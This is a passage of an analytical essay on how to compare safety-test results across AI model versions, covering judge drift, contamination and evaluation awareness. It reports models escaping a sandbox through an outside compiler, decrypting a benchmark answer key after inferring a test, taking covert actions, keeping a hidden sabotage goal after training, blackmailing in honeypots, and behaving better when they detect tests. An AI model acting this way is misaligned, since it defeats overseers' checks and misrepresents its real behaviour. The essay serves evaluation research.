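Stored transcripts can serve as anchors for comparing the old and new judges. Suppose the old judge failed 100 of the old version's 1,000 responses, and the new judge fails 70 of the same 1,000. The change of judge accounts for 3 of the 5 points of drift in the table above, and the other 2 come from the items or settings. This check takes little work, and it can be done even if the old model no longer exists.

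Anchors leave out whatever is new, as does a comparison limited to shared training environments. Anthropic used a classifier to look for training episodes in which a model searched for or used credentials it should not have. In a fixed set of environments dating back to the earliest models in the comparison, the classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of each model's episodes, and none of Mythos 5.1's. Across Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, it flagged 0.43% of episodes.

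Anchors also wear out. Models may come to pass all of them, or the prompts may leak into training data.

### Linking through a third version

If there are no anchors either, a third version that was tested on both suites can link them. Suppose this version failed on 8% of suite 1 and 4% of suite 2. The developer assumes that the old version's failure rate would have changed in the same way and uses that assumption to estimate its missing score.

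"In the same way" is ambiguous, though. The third version's failure rate fell by 4 points, which was half its original rate. Subtracting 4 points from the old version's 10% gives 6%, the same as the new version's rate. Halving it gives 5%, which makes the new version worse. One link isn't enough to tell which calculation is right.

Both may be badly wrong. Gray Swan uses an automated attacker called Shade to test whether coding agents will follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan built a stronger attacker in 2026, and Anthropic published results for the same models against both attackers. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded with reasoning turned on and without Anthropic's extra detectors.

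| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 47.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 77.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 88.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 19.2 |

If Opus 5 had faced only the earlier attacker and Fable 5.1 only the stronger one, Sonnet 5 could serve as the link between them. Adding Sonnet 5's rise of 19.2 points to Opus 5's 2.68% gives an estimate of about 22% for Opus 5 against the stronger attacker. That makes Fable 5.1 look 35 points worse than Opus 5, when it was 34 points better. Multiplying by Sonnet 5's proportional rise instead gives an impossible 174%. Applying Sonnet 5's change in odds, a common choice for percentages because the result can't exceed 100%, gives 69%. This puts the models in the right order, but the estimate is 22 points too low.

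This is an extreme case. The stronger attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, and safety filters redirected many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through it. But filters and adaptive attackers are now a normal part of safety testing, so there is little reason to expect a new test suite to affect all versions alike.

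### The McNemar test with small counts

OpenAI generally uses the strongest remedy, which is to rerun older models on the current tests. The GPT-5.5 Instant card compares the new model with three older ones rerun this way, so its table doesn't mix test suites. But if OpenAI had made one of the older models safer after its launch, the table would understate the progress since that launch.

Both models answered the same prompts, so OpenAI could use an exact paired McNemar test to decide which changes to mark as statistically significant. Suppose two versions answer 200 prompts, with these results:

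| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 170 | 12 |
| Old version fails | 3 | 15 |

The old version fails on 18 prompts (9%) and the new one on 27 (13.5%). The test uses only the 15 prompts on which the versions disagree, and the new version fails on 12 of these. If the versions were equally safe, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 15 tosses is 576 in 32,768, or 1.8%. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

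If the totals are the same but the versions never fail on the same prompt, there are 45 disagreements, split 27 to 18, and the p-value is about 0.23. The failure rates are still 9% and 13.5%, but the difference could much more easily be due to chance. Checking a comparison therefore requires the results for each prompt as well as the two percentages.

It also helps explain why OpenAI's table marks a smaller fall as significant but not a larger one. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of acceptable responses fell by 5.1 points for sexual content, which OpenAI marked as significant, and by 7.7 points for hate, from 90.4% to 82.7%, which it did not. The hate set may be smaller, or the two models' results may have differed more often in both directions. OpenAI does not give the counts.

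For one category, extremism, we can work out the number of conversations and failures. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 100%, GPT-5.2 Instant 98.1% and GPT-5.5 Instant 94.3%, again with no difference marked as statistically significant. Because GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures, every disagreement between it and GPT-5.5 Instant was a failure by the newer model. Five disagreements would give a p-value of 0.063 and six would give 0.031, so if OpenAI used the usual threshold of 0.05, there were at most five. If each conversation also ran only once, only a set of 53 conversations fits all three scores, with GPT-5.2 Instant failing one and GPT-5.5 Instant failing three.

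OpenAI calls such results "comparable", but three failures in 53 conversations are consistent with a true failure rate of about 1% to 16% on similar conversations. A set this small could easily miss a serious decline.

### A flaw fixed between two tests

Sometimes nobody has recovered the missing score, and it may be gone for good. While an outside partner was testing Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, the model worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other files, but it could send code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, it submitted code that retrieved outside files when compiled. The partner searched its earlier records and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same on the same test. The partner then fixed the flaw.

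Opus 5 was tested only after the fix, when no model could have retrieved the files that way. A table of results would show this behaviour in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but not in Opus 5, which a reader could mistake for evidence that Opus 5 is more careful. Anthropic says it has no evidence of what Opus 5 would have done before the fix.

The partner could rebuild the flawed sandbox in a secure setting and run Opus 5 there, but this would take many trials. If a model exploits the flaw once in 3,000 trials on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't exploit it in any given set of 3,000.

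### Testing the test

Even when the suite hasn't changed, two runs of the same model rarely give exactly the same score. Kaplan argues that testers should treat a suite like a laboratory scale, which technicians check by weighing the same object repeatedly and by weighing known weights before they trust it.

Kaplan tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can't. The main set had 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings. These questions tested whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task required. Another 30 questions tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and a further 35 prompts were harmful requests. A larger Llama model judged the answers.

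Kaplan checked the scale against itself with a null test, in which each configuration answered every question twice. Since nothing had changed between the runs, any difference was noise. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 configurations, as expected by chance. If a developer reported a 2-point improvement on such a scale, it would be smaller than the typical difference between two runs of the same model.

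Kaplan fine-tuned models with known doses of harmful training. Each model trained on answers to 6,000 medical questions, and the dose was the share of those answers that were subtly harmful. The rest were correct, and the amount of training was the same at every dose. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a model trained only on correct answers.

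| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Kaplan then found that the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons, and that most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than using a better judge, though halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on and about 6.5 to 11 points in the noisier configurations. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points.

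These limits make a finding of "no change" much more informative. With reasoning on, Kaplan could say that the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the model trained on correct ones. OpenAI gave no such bound when it reported "comparable" results.

The result also depended on the choice of questions. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, full harmful training lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered the self-interest score by about 18. A developer that published only an overall score would have missed that drop.

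### When reasoning hides the change

The top two rows of Kaplan's table come from the same weights. At 75% harmful training, the model seemed almost unaffected with reasoning on and was 30 points worse with reasoning off. Readings of the model's internal activity matched the results with reasoning off. At 75%, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value under fully harmful training.

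A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the decline. In a separate experiment at the same dose, the decline was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (words or parts of words), though the model had usually not finished reasoning by then. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence, which seemed to hide some of the decline, but much less than real reasoning did.

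Misaligned reasoning followed by an acceptable answer made up under 2% of replies, so the model was apparently not concealing bad intentions. One possible explanation is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. Kaplan's experiments don't show which explanation is right, or whether larger models behave the same way.

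A changed reasoning setting can therefore distort a comparison between versions in two ways. It can create a difference where there is none. The Qwen model trained only on correct answers gave acceptable answers on self-interest 96.6% of the time with reasoning on and 87.8% with it off, so a change of default like the one that affected Gray Swan could look like a decline of 9 points. It can also hide a real difference. The effect of the harmful training was 1 point under one setting and 30 under the other, so no constant correction to the scores will recover it. Developers whose customers can switch reasoning off need results for both settings.

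### Do a judge's errors cancel?

Models may soon be more capable than the judges that score them, if they aren't already. Kaplan argues that this matters less for comparisons than for absolute scores. If the same judge makes the same mistakes about both versions, the mistakes cancel.

This is only partly right, as some algebra shows. Let *p* be a version's true failure rate, *s* the share of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good responses that it wrongly fails. The measured failure rate is

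sp + f(1 − p)

If *s* and *f* are the same for both versions, the measured difference is

(s − f)(p_new − p_old)

If the versions are equally safe, the measured difference is zero, as Kaplan says. If they differ, the judge's errors shrink the measured difference but don't reverse its direction, as long as the judge does better than chance. Kaplan's judge for medical advice passed every correct reference answer but caught only 77% of the harmful ones, so it would measure a true rise of 10 points in the rate of harmful answers as 7.7 points.

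The more serious problem is that *s* and *f* may differ between versions. Safety training changes how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do. Suppose both versions fail on 20% of prompts. The old version's failures are blatant, and the judge detects 90% of them. The new version adds warnings to the same harmful content, and the judge detects only 60%. The measured failure rates are 18% and 12%, so the developer reports that failures fell by a third even though the true rate did not change.

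A null test can't reveal errors that depend on the version, because it compares a model with itself and the judge evaluates the same style of writing both times. Kaplan nevertheless presents the null test as direct evidence that errors cancel.

Kaplan's data contain a mild example of such errors. The judge was unreliable on replies that misunderstood the question. When Kaplan excluded those replies, the main findings held, but three marginal results were no longer significant, including a 6-point effect of training Qwen on risky financial advice.

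A judge can also favour some versions. Anthropic's automated audit, which puts models through about 2,100 scenarios, used Claude Mythos 5 as the judge even though it was also one of the models being compared. Anthropic tests whether models grade transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient, the first model to show this bias since Claude Opus 4.7, which suggests that Mythos 5 did not show it. But a judge might still prefer a familiar style without being told whose it is.

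The remedy is to have people label a sample of responses from each version, then estimate *s* and *f* separately for each version. In the example, dividing 18% by 0.9 and 12% by 0.6 gives 20% for both versions. Labelling does not help with harms that neither the people nor the judge can detect, or with a model that behaves better because it detects the test.

### When the raters change

Human judges can drift too. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models that accept both text and images, and later tested their successors with the same 726 adversarial prompts and the same five-point harm scale, but the raters changed. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and the total of 29 participants suggests that nobody rated both.

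| Older and newer model | Attack success rate | Ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 15.2% to 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 5.7% to 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 53.4% to 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 30.9% to 26.9% |

Ford and colleagues conclude that the GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable. For GPT, that conclusion depends on how harmful a response must be to count as a successful attack. The attack success rate roughly matches the share of ratings above 1, so it includes "mildly harmful" responses. Ratings of "mildly harmful" rose from 4% for GPT-4o to 14% for GPT-5, while ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse fell.

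Raters also disagreed most often about whether to give a 1 or a 2, so a second panel that was slightly stricter on that choice could have produced much of the increase. Stricter rating probably doesn't explain all of it, because it should have raised the share of mild ratings for every model family, and Qwen's share fell slightly.

Ford and colleagues' statistical model allows for some raters being harsher than others, but its estimates are less precise when the models being compared were not rated by the same people. On prompts with images, the standard error is 0.07 for GPT-4o against Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the same people rated, and 0.24 for GPT-4o against GPT-5. The statistical model also treats a harsh rater as equally harsh towards every model, but the raters' agreement varied between models. They gave identical ratings 79% of the time for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-5. One likely reason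 is that GPT-4o often gave a flat refusal, which is easy to rate, and GPT-5 hardly ever did.

Ford and colleagues kept all the older models' responses. Having the second panel rate a few hundred of them, without knowing which were old, would show how much of the change came from the raters.

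## Training that changes the score without changing behaviour in use

A developer can avoid all these problems by running both versions on the same items, with the same settings and an unbiased judge. The comparison can still favour the new version, because training can lower a model's failure rate more on a test than in ordinary use.

Let T be a version's failure rate on the test and U its failure rate in use. Then

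T_old − T_new = (U_old − U_new) + [(U_new − T_new) − (U_old − T_old)]

The left side is the improvement the developer measures. The first bracket on the right is the improvement users get, and the second is the growth in the gap between use and test. Suppose the old version fails on 10% of requests in both settings, while the new one fails on 2% in the test and 7% in use. The test shows an improvement of 8 points, but users get an improvement of 3.

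A gap may grow because the training data contain test items or close variants (contamination), or because the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

### How a test reaches only the new version

Contamination distorts the comparison unless it raises both versions' scores by the same amount. Often only the new version's training data include the test or examples like it. Researchers may have published the test after the old version's training cutoff (the date when its training data end) but before the new version's. Or the developer may have written safety training examples that resemble the test, especially if the test revealed the problem the training is meant to fix.

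Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of words that also occur in the test. This can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders often can't search the data, so they look for signs in the model's behaviour, such as completing a test question from its opening words. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable.

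Even a perfect search would show only that the model had seen an item, not how much that changed its score. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimated the change by subtracting a model's score on the items with no detected overlap from its score on the whole test. If a model scores 70% overall and 64% on the clean items, the estimated gain is 6 points. They applied this method to seven models and 13 tests, and concluded that the developers of many prominent models had underestimated the effect.

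The estimate is only a correlation, though. Questions that appear all over the web may be easier than obscure ones, so the model might have done better on them anyway. Singh and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from contamination than smaller ones when there was still room to improve. If the new version is larger, the effect of contamination may therefore not cancel out, even when both versions have seen the same items.

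### An experiment on exposure

In *LeakScale*, a different Singh (2026) removed the problem of easier questions by deciding which model saw which answers. The treatment was exposure to the answers, the outcome was accuracy, and the unit was the task.

Each task is a database query or a short Python program with one value missing, such as the threshold above which to keep a record. The model sees four options and a code that identifies the task. A private list gives the right option for each code. Nothing in the task reveals the right option, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess. Software puts the chosen value into the query or program and runs it on hidden data. Singh kept only tasks in which one value worked on all the hidden data and every other value failed on at least a quarter of it.

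Singh used 2,048 tasks, half in SQL (a database query language) and half in Python. For each model and each language, Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. One adapter trained on the answers to the first half and the other on the answers to the second, with each answer repeated 64 times. Both also trained on the same background material. Every task therefore had a score from an adapter trained on its answer and a score from one that wasn't, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result.

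Singh also tested a reworded version of each task and a restructured version with renamed tables or data fields. The table shows accuracy on the original tasks and the effect of exposure, in percentage points, on all three versions.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect, original (95% interval) | Effect, reworded | Effect, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
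| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The effects are clear but modest for such heavy exposure. If a model has memorised a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). By this formula, even the highest score, 35.7%, corresponds to memorising only about 14% of the answers. It is therefore hard to estimate how much a score is inflated just from finding the test in the training data.

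These figures are unsuitable for correcting other scores because they depend on Singh's settings, including how strongly the adapters were applied, and come from deliberate fine-tuning rather than from copies scattered across the web. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half in each condition, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

But developers could borrow the design. Suppose a developer splits a safety test in half at random, writes training examples resembling each half, and fine-tunes one copy of a checkpoint on each set. If each copy fails on 4% of the half its training resembled and 9% of the other half, the resemblance lowers the failure rate by 5 percentage points. That may be an underestimate, because examples resembling one half will also lower failures on the other if the halves are much alike.

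### Training on cases like the test

A model can learn to behave well in situations that resemble a safety test and still behave badly elsewhere. This can happen even though safety tests seldom have a hidden answer to memorise, since a model can usually identify blackmail, for example, as wrong. Anthropic found something close to this pattern when it tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios.

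*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used honeypots, test scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. There were three kinds, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the training responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

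Training on these scenarios almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

Training on a very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, produced about the same test result. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size, and the model trained on it also did better on an older version of the audit. So a fall from 22% to 1% could mean either a narrow fix or a broader improvement, and the test score alone is not enough to tell which.

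Anthropic also applied the narrow fix to released models, training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on honeypot-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because they all start from the same model, whereas Opus 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways too.

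Those experiments also rule out the other route for contamination, because Anthropic finished pretraining Sonnet 4 before it published the blackmail test. Later models' pretraining data may well include descriptions of the test. Comparing one of those models with Sonnet 4 on that test therefore involves both problems.

### Held-out, new and reworded items

Keeping a test private is the obvious remedy, but it solves less than it seems to. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination into five types according to what the model has access to:

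- the test item itself, in any form
- the source material from which someone wrote the item
- the later outcome that the item asks about
- the pattern that the item follows
- the answer, found by the model during the test.

Secrecy prevents only the first type, because only that type requires the item to leak. Anthropic's training scenarios belong mainly to the fourth type. They shared the structure of the honeypots without copying them, and a developer who knew the general design of a private test could write such scenarios for it just as easily.

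Newly written items have a similar weakness, because a new blackmail scenario can follow an old plot. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on fresh text, notes that a test set is not clean just because its text was published recently.

Rewording test items is an even weaker check. In LeakScale, the effect of exposure survived rewording almost unchanged, so a stable score after rewording is not evidence that the model never saw the test. A drop in score is also ambiguous. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 36 open-weight models neutral paraphrases of questions about whether they were under their developers' oversight. Accuracy fell significantly in 13 models and rose in some others. A developer should therefore reword the items for both versions and compare how much each version's score changes. Angulo and colleagues recommend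 choosing the transformations before scoring, and publishing results for both the original and altered items.

A private test can also help estimate how much contamination has inflated the improvement on a public one. Suppose the old version fails on 20% of each, and the new version fails on 4% of the public test and 14% of the private one. The improvement is 16 points on the public test and 6 on the private one, so about 10 points are specific to the public test. This difference estimates contamination only if both results would otherwise have improved equally. The private items should therefore measure the same behaviour as the public ones but be different enough that training on the public items doesn't affect results on them. It is hard to satisfy both requirements fully.

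None of these measures helps if the model finds the answers during the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research problems. After ordinary searching failed, the model inferred that it was being evaluated, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It succeeded on two problems and tried unsuccessfully on 16 others. An older model without those skills would have had to solve the problems itself, so the same test can be easier for a new version than for an old one. Testers have to check each run's transcripts for this.

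### The anti-scheming study

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour even when there is no answer key to find. The best-known evidence comes from a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They wanted to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing some other goal. As a proxy, they counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

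OpenAI trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The training used a narrow set of situations that gave the models an incentive to break rules secretly. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, built independently and covering other misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports these results:

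| | Covert actions, before and after | Stated awareness of testing, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% to 0.4% | 2.3% to 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% to 0.3% | 0.9% to 5.5% |

Stated awareness means that the model's written reasoning mentions the possibility of a test. It rose in both models as covert actions fell, so the fall could reflect greater honesty or better detection of honesty tests.

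To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed statements about being tested and rarer when they added them. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers themselves changed the statements. Apollo Research concludes that awareness could partly explain the fall in covert actions.

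Awareness also rose without any safety training. OpenAI compared an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run that trained only capabilities, and stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. After a run like that, a model may score better on safety tests than its earlier version even if nobody has tried to make it safer.

The training also reduced deception by less in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, from 31.4% to 14.2%, a fall of 55%, compared with about 97% on the scheming tests. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable, because it measured them differently, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. The model may have recognised the scheming tests as tests, or those tests may have resembled the training more closely, since both put the model in artificial situations that reward deception.

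In another experiment, the researchers gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor and then applied the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the sabotage, but in extra testing the model still broke the rules in some cases to pursue its hidden goal.

### How much of the fall can awareness explain?

OpenAI and Apollo Research do not say in these accounts how much of the fall in covert actions is due to stated awareness of testing, but the published rates set an upper limit. After training, 4.5% of o3's responses mentioned testing. If every one of those responses would have contained a covert action without the mention, and both rates come from the same set of responses, the covert-action rate would have been at most 4.9% instead of 0.4%, still far below the original 13%. Stated awareness can therefore account for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. For o4-mini,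 the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, or about two-thirds.

These are extreme assumptions, so the true shares are probably much smaller. However, the limits don't cover awareness that the model never mentions, which appears to be common. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real user, the probe correctly identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model. Yet on an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses expressed no awareness of being tested. Within that test, the probe's readings hardly predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention testing.

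The probe may partly be detecting format. Test questions look different from ordinary chat, and a model can represent that difference without representing that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that several models that seemed good at recognising tests did no better than chance once format and purpose varied independently.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can affect its behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained, a gap of 7.0% in the use of type hints persisted. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%. The experiment shows that removing mentions of testing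 can leave the behaviour in place, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because these models were trained to behave differently in tests.

Heidari and colleagues also describe a study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which fine-tuning models on documents about the design of evaluations made them score as safer on safety tests, again without the models stating any awareness of being tested. This connects evaluation awareness with contamination. A new version may have been trained on far more text about safety testing than an old one because people kept writing about it between the two training cutoffs, and that could change its score even if no test items leaked.

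### Mixed evidence from later studies

Later studies differ on how much awareness matters. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and the UK's AI Security Institute studied responses to about 19 safety tests. About 3 to 6% of the responses mentioned testing, and refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among these than among the rest. Even if awareness caused the whole difference, an extra 18 points in 6% of responses would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point.

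Awareness probably did not cause the whole difference, because prompts that make models suspicious also tend to be ones they would refuse anyway. The Olmo researchers therefore compared responses to the same prompt with and without stated awareness. The difference in refusals varied greatly between checkpoints. It seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but the estimates were noisy.

Olmo is especially useful for comparing versions because its developer published checkpoints from throughout training. Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 have the same pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and its rate of stated awareness was roughly twice as high. The models may have learned to mention testing partly by imitation, since 21% of the example responses used in fine-tuning already did so in a sample of 6,735 safety prompts.

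Other researchers have found that a model's stated awareness of being evaluated has little effect on its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues added and removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Another project initially attributed a 22-point change in one model's behaviour to stated awareness. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* reports that the effect disappeared in a preregistered test on new prompts.

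The same project found a more consistent difference between prompts that people had labelled as typical of a test and those labelled as typical of ordinary use. Six models refused the test-like prompts 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often, according to the project's results page. The test-like prompts may also contain more dangerous requests, so this difference doesn't show that the models recognised the tests.

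The disagreement may arise partly because different kinds of awareness have opposite effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined Qwen3-32B's reasoning on harmful requests. When the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. Inserting such statements into other responses shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. The average effect across both kinds could be close to zero even if each had a large effect.

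Telling models that a situation is real can affect them about as much as telling them about a test. Nayan and colleagues added different introductions to harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models. Compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Models may react to any hint that the stakes are high.

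*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated awareness of being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% in earlier models. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, suppressing some of these features made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more, moving its results towards those of the previous version, Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that awareness produced some of the apparent improvement between versions. But suppressing a feature may also disrupt other things the model uses it for, so awareness may not account for the whole change.

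These results don't justify a standard correction for awareness, because its effect seems to depend on the model, the test and what the model infers is being tested. A developer would have to measure the effect separately for each comparison.

### Why weighting cannot repair the comparison

The causal diagram below shows why propensity methods don't help. Arrows represent causes, and "disposition" means how the model tends to behave whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

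- Safety training → disposition → test result
- Disposition → behaviour in use
- Safety training → awareness → test result
- Capability training → awareness
- Exposure to test-like material → test result
- Careful reading of the scenario → awareness, and careful reading → test result

The developer wants to know how much safety training changes behaviour in ordinary use by changing the model's disposition. The test result also includes the effects of the model's awareness of being tested and its exposure to test material, which may not carry over to ordinary use.

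Matching and reweighting cannot adjust for exposure to test-like material, just as they cannot adjust for the date of an update. Every response from the new version comes from weights trained on such material and no response from the old version does, so exposure has no common support. If the exposure came through the safety training itself, it is part of the treatment rather than a confounder. Its effect on the score is real, but the score is no longer a good measure of behaviour in use.

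Both versions mention testing in some responses and not in others, so the analyst could adjust for awareness by comparing only the responses that don't mention it, or by weighting responses so that the same share mentions testing in each version. But training changes awareness, just as it changes the length of replies, so adjusting for it can hide a real effect or create a difference where none exists.

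Suppose neither the training nor awareness of being tested affects covert actions. Each version gives 1,000 responses. The model reads the scenario carefully in half of them and carelessly in the other half, and it takes a covert action in 4% of the careful readings and 20% of the careless ones. It mentions testing only when it has read carefully, and the training raises the share of careful readings in which it mentions testing from 20% to 80%. Nobody records how carefully the model reads.

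| Covert actions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, mentions testing | 4 of 100 | 16 of 400 |
| Careful, does not mention testing | 16 of 400 | 4 of 100 |
| Careless, does not mention testing | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| All responses | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| All that do not mention testing | 116 of 900 (12.9%) | 104 of 600 (17.3%) |

The versions are equally safe, and the unadjusted comparison shows this. But among responses that don't mention testing, the new version looks 4.4 points worse, because most of its careful responses are no longer in that group. Weighting would not fix this, because it would rely on the same misleading comparison. If careful readings had made covert actions more likely, the error would have favoured the new version.

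In an example from a different subject, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether telling models to reason at greater length made their answers worse on certain problems. The instruction did so for some capable models, but the effect changed sign when the analysis used the number of reasoning steps the models took instead of the length they were assigned. The number of steps depended on the instructions, so adjusting for it was misleading.

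Experiments that directly change awareness avoid this kind of bias. A developer can remove statements about testing from both versions' reasoning and let each model continue. This keeps all the responses in the comparison and estimates how the versions would differ if neither mentioned testing. Editing the reasoning doesn't remove unstated awareness, and suppressing a model's internal features to remove it can have side effects. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, strong interventions on internal activity sometimes made Qwen3-32B return empty responses.

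A large effect doesn't remove these objections either. The fall in o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4% is a ratio of 32.5 and gives an E-value of about 64, compared with 2.4 for the chat logs in the earlier example. A hidden confounder strong enough to explain the fall is very unlikely, especially since the comparison is between the same model before and after a specific kind of training. But an E-value addresses only confounding, and the training itself produces both the model's awareness of being tested and the effects of test-like training examples. The E-value would still be about 64 if the training had taught o3 only to recognise tests and behave well in them.

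## Separating the safety training from everything else that changed

Even if neither version recognises the test or has seen its items, the test compares only two finished models. Between releases, a developer usually changes the pretraining data, the size of the model, the capability training and the safety training. A fall in the failure rate doesn't show which of these changes caused it, or whether some of them raised the rate.

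### Nine pairs of models on the same 40 scenarios

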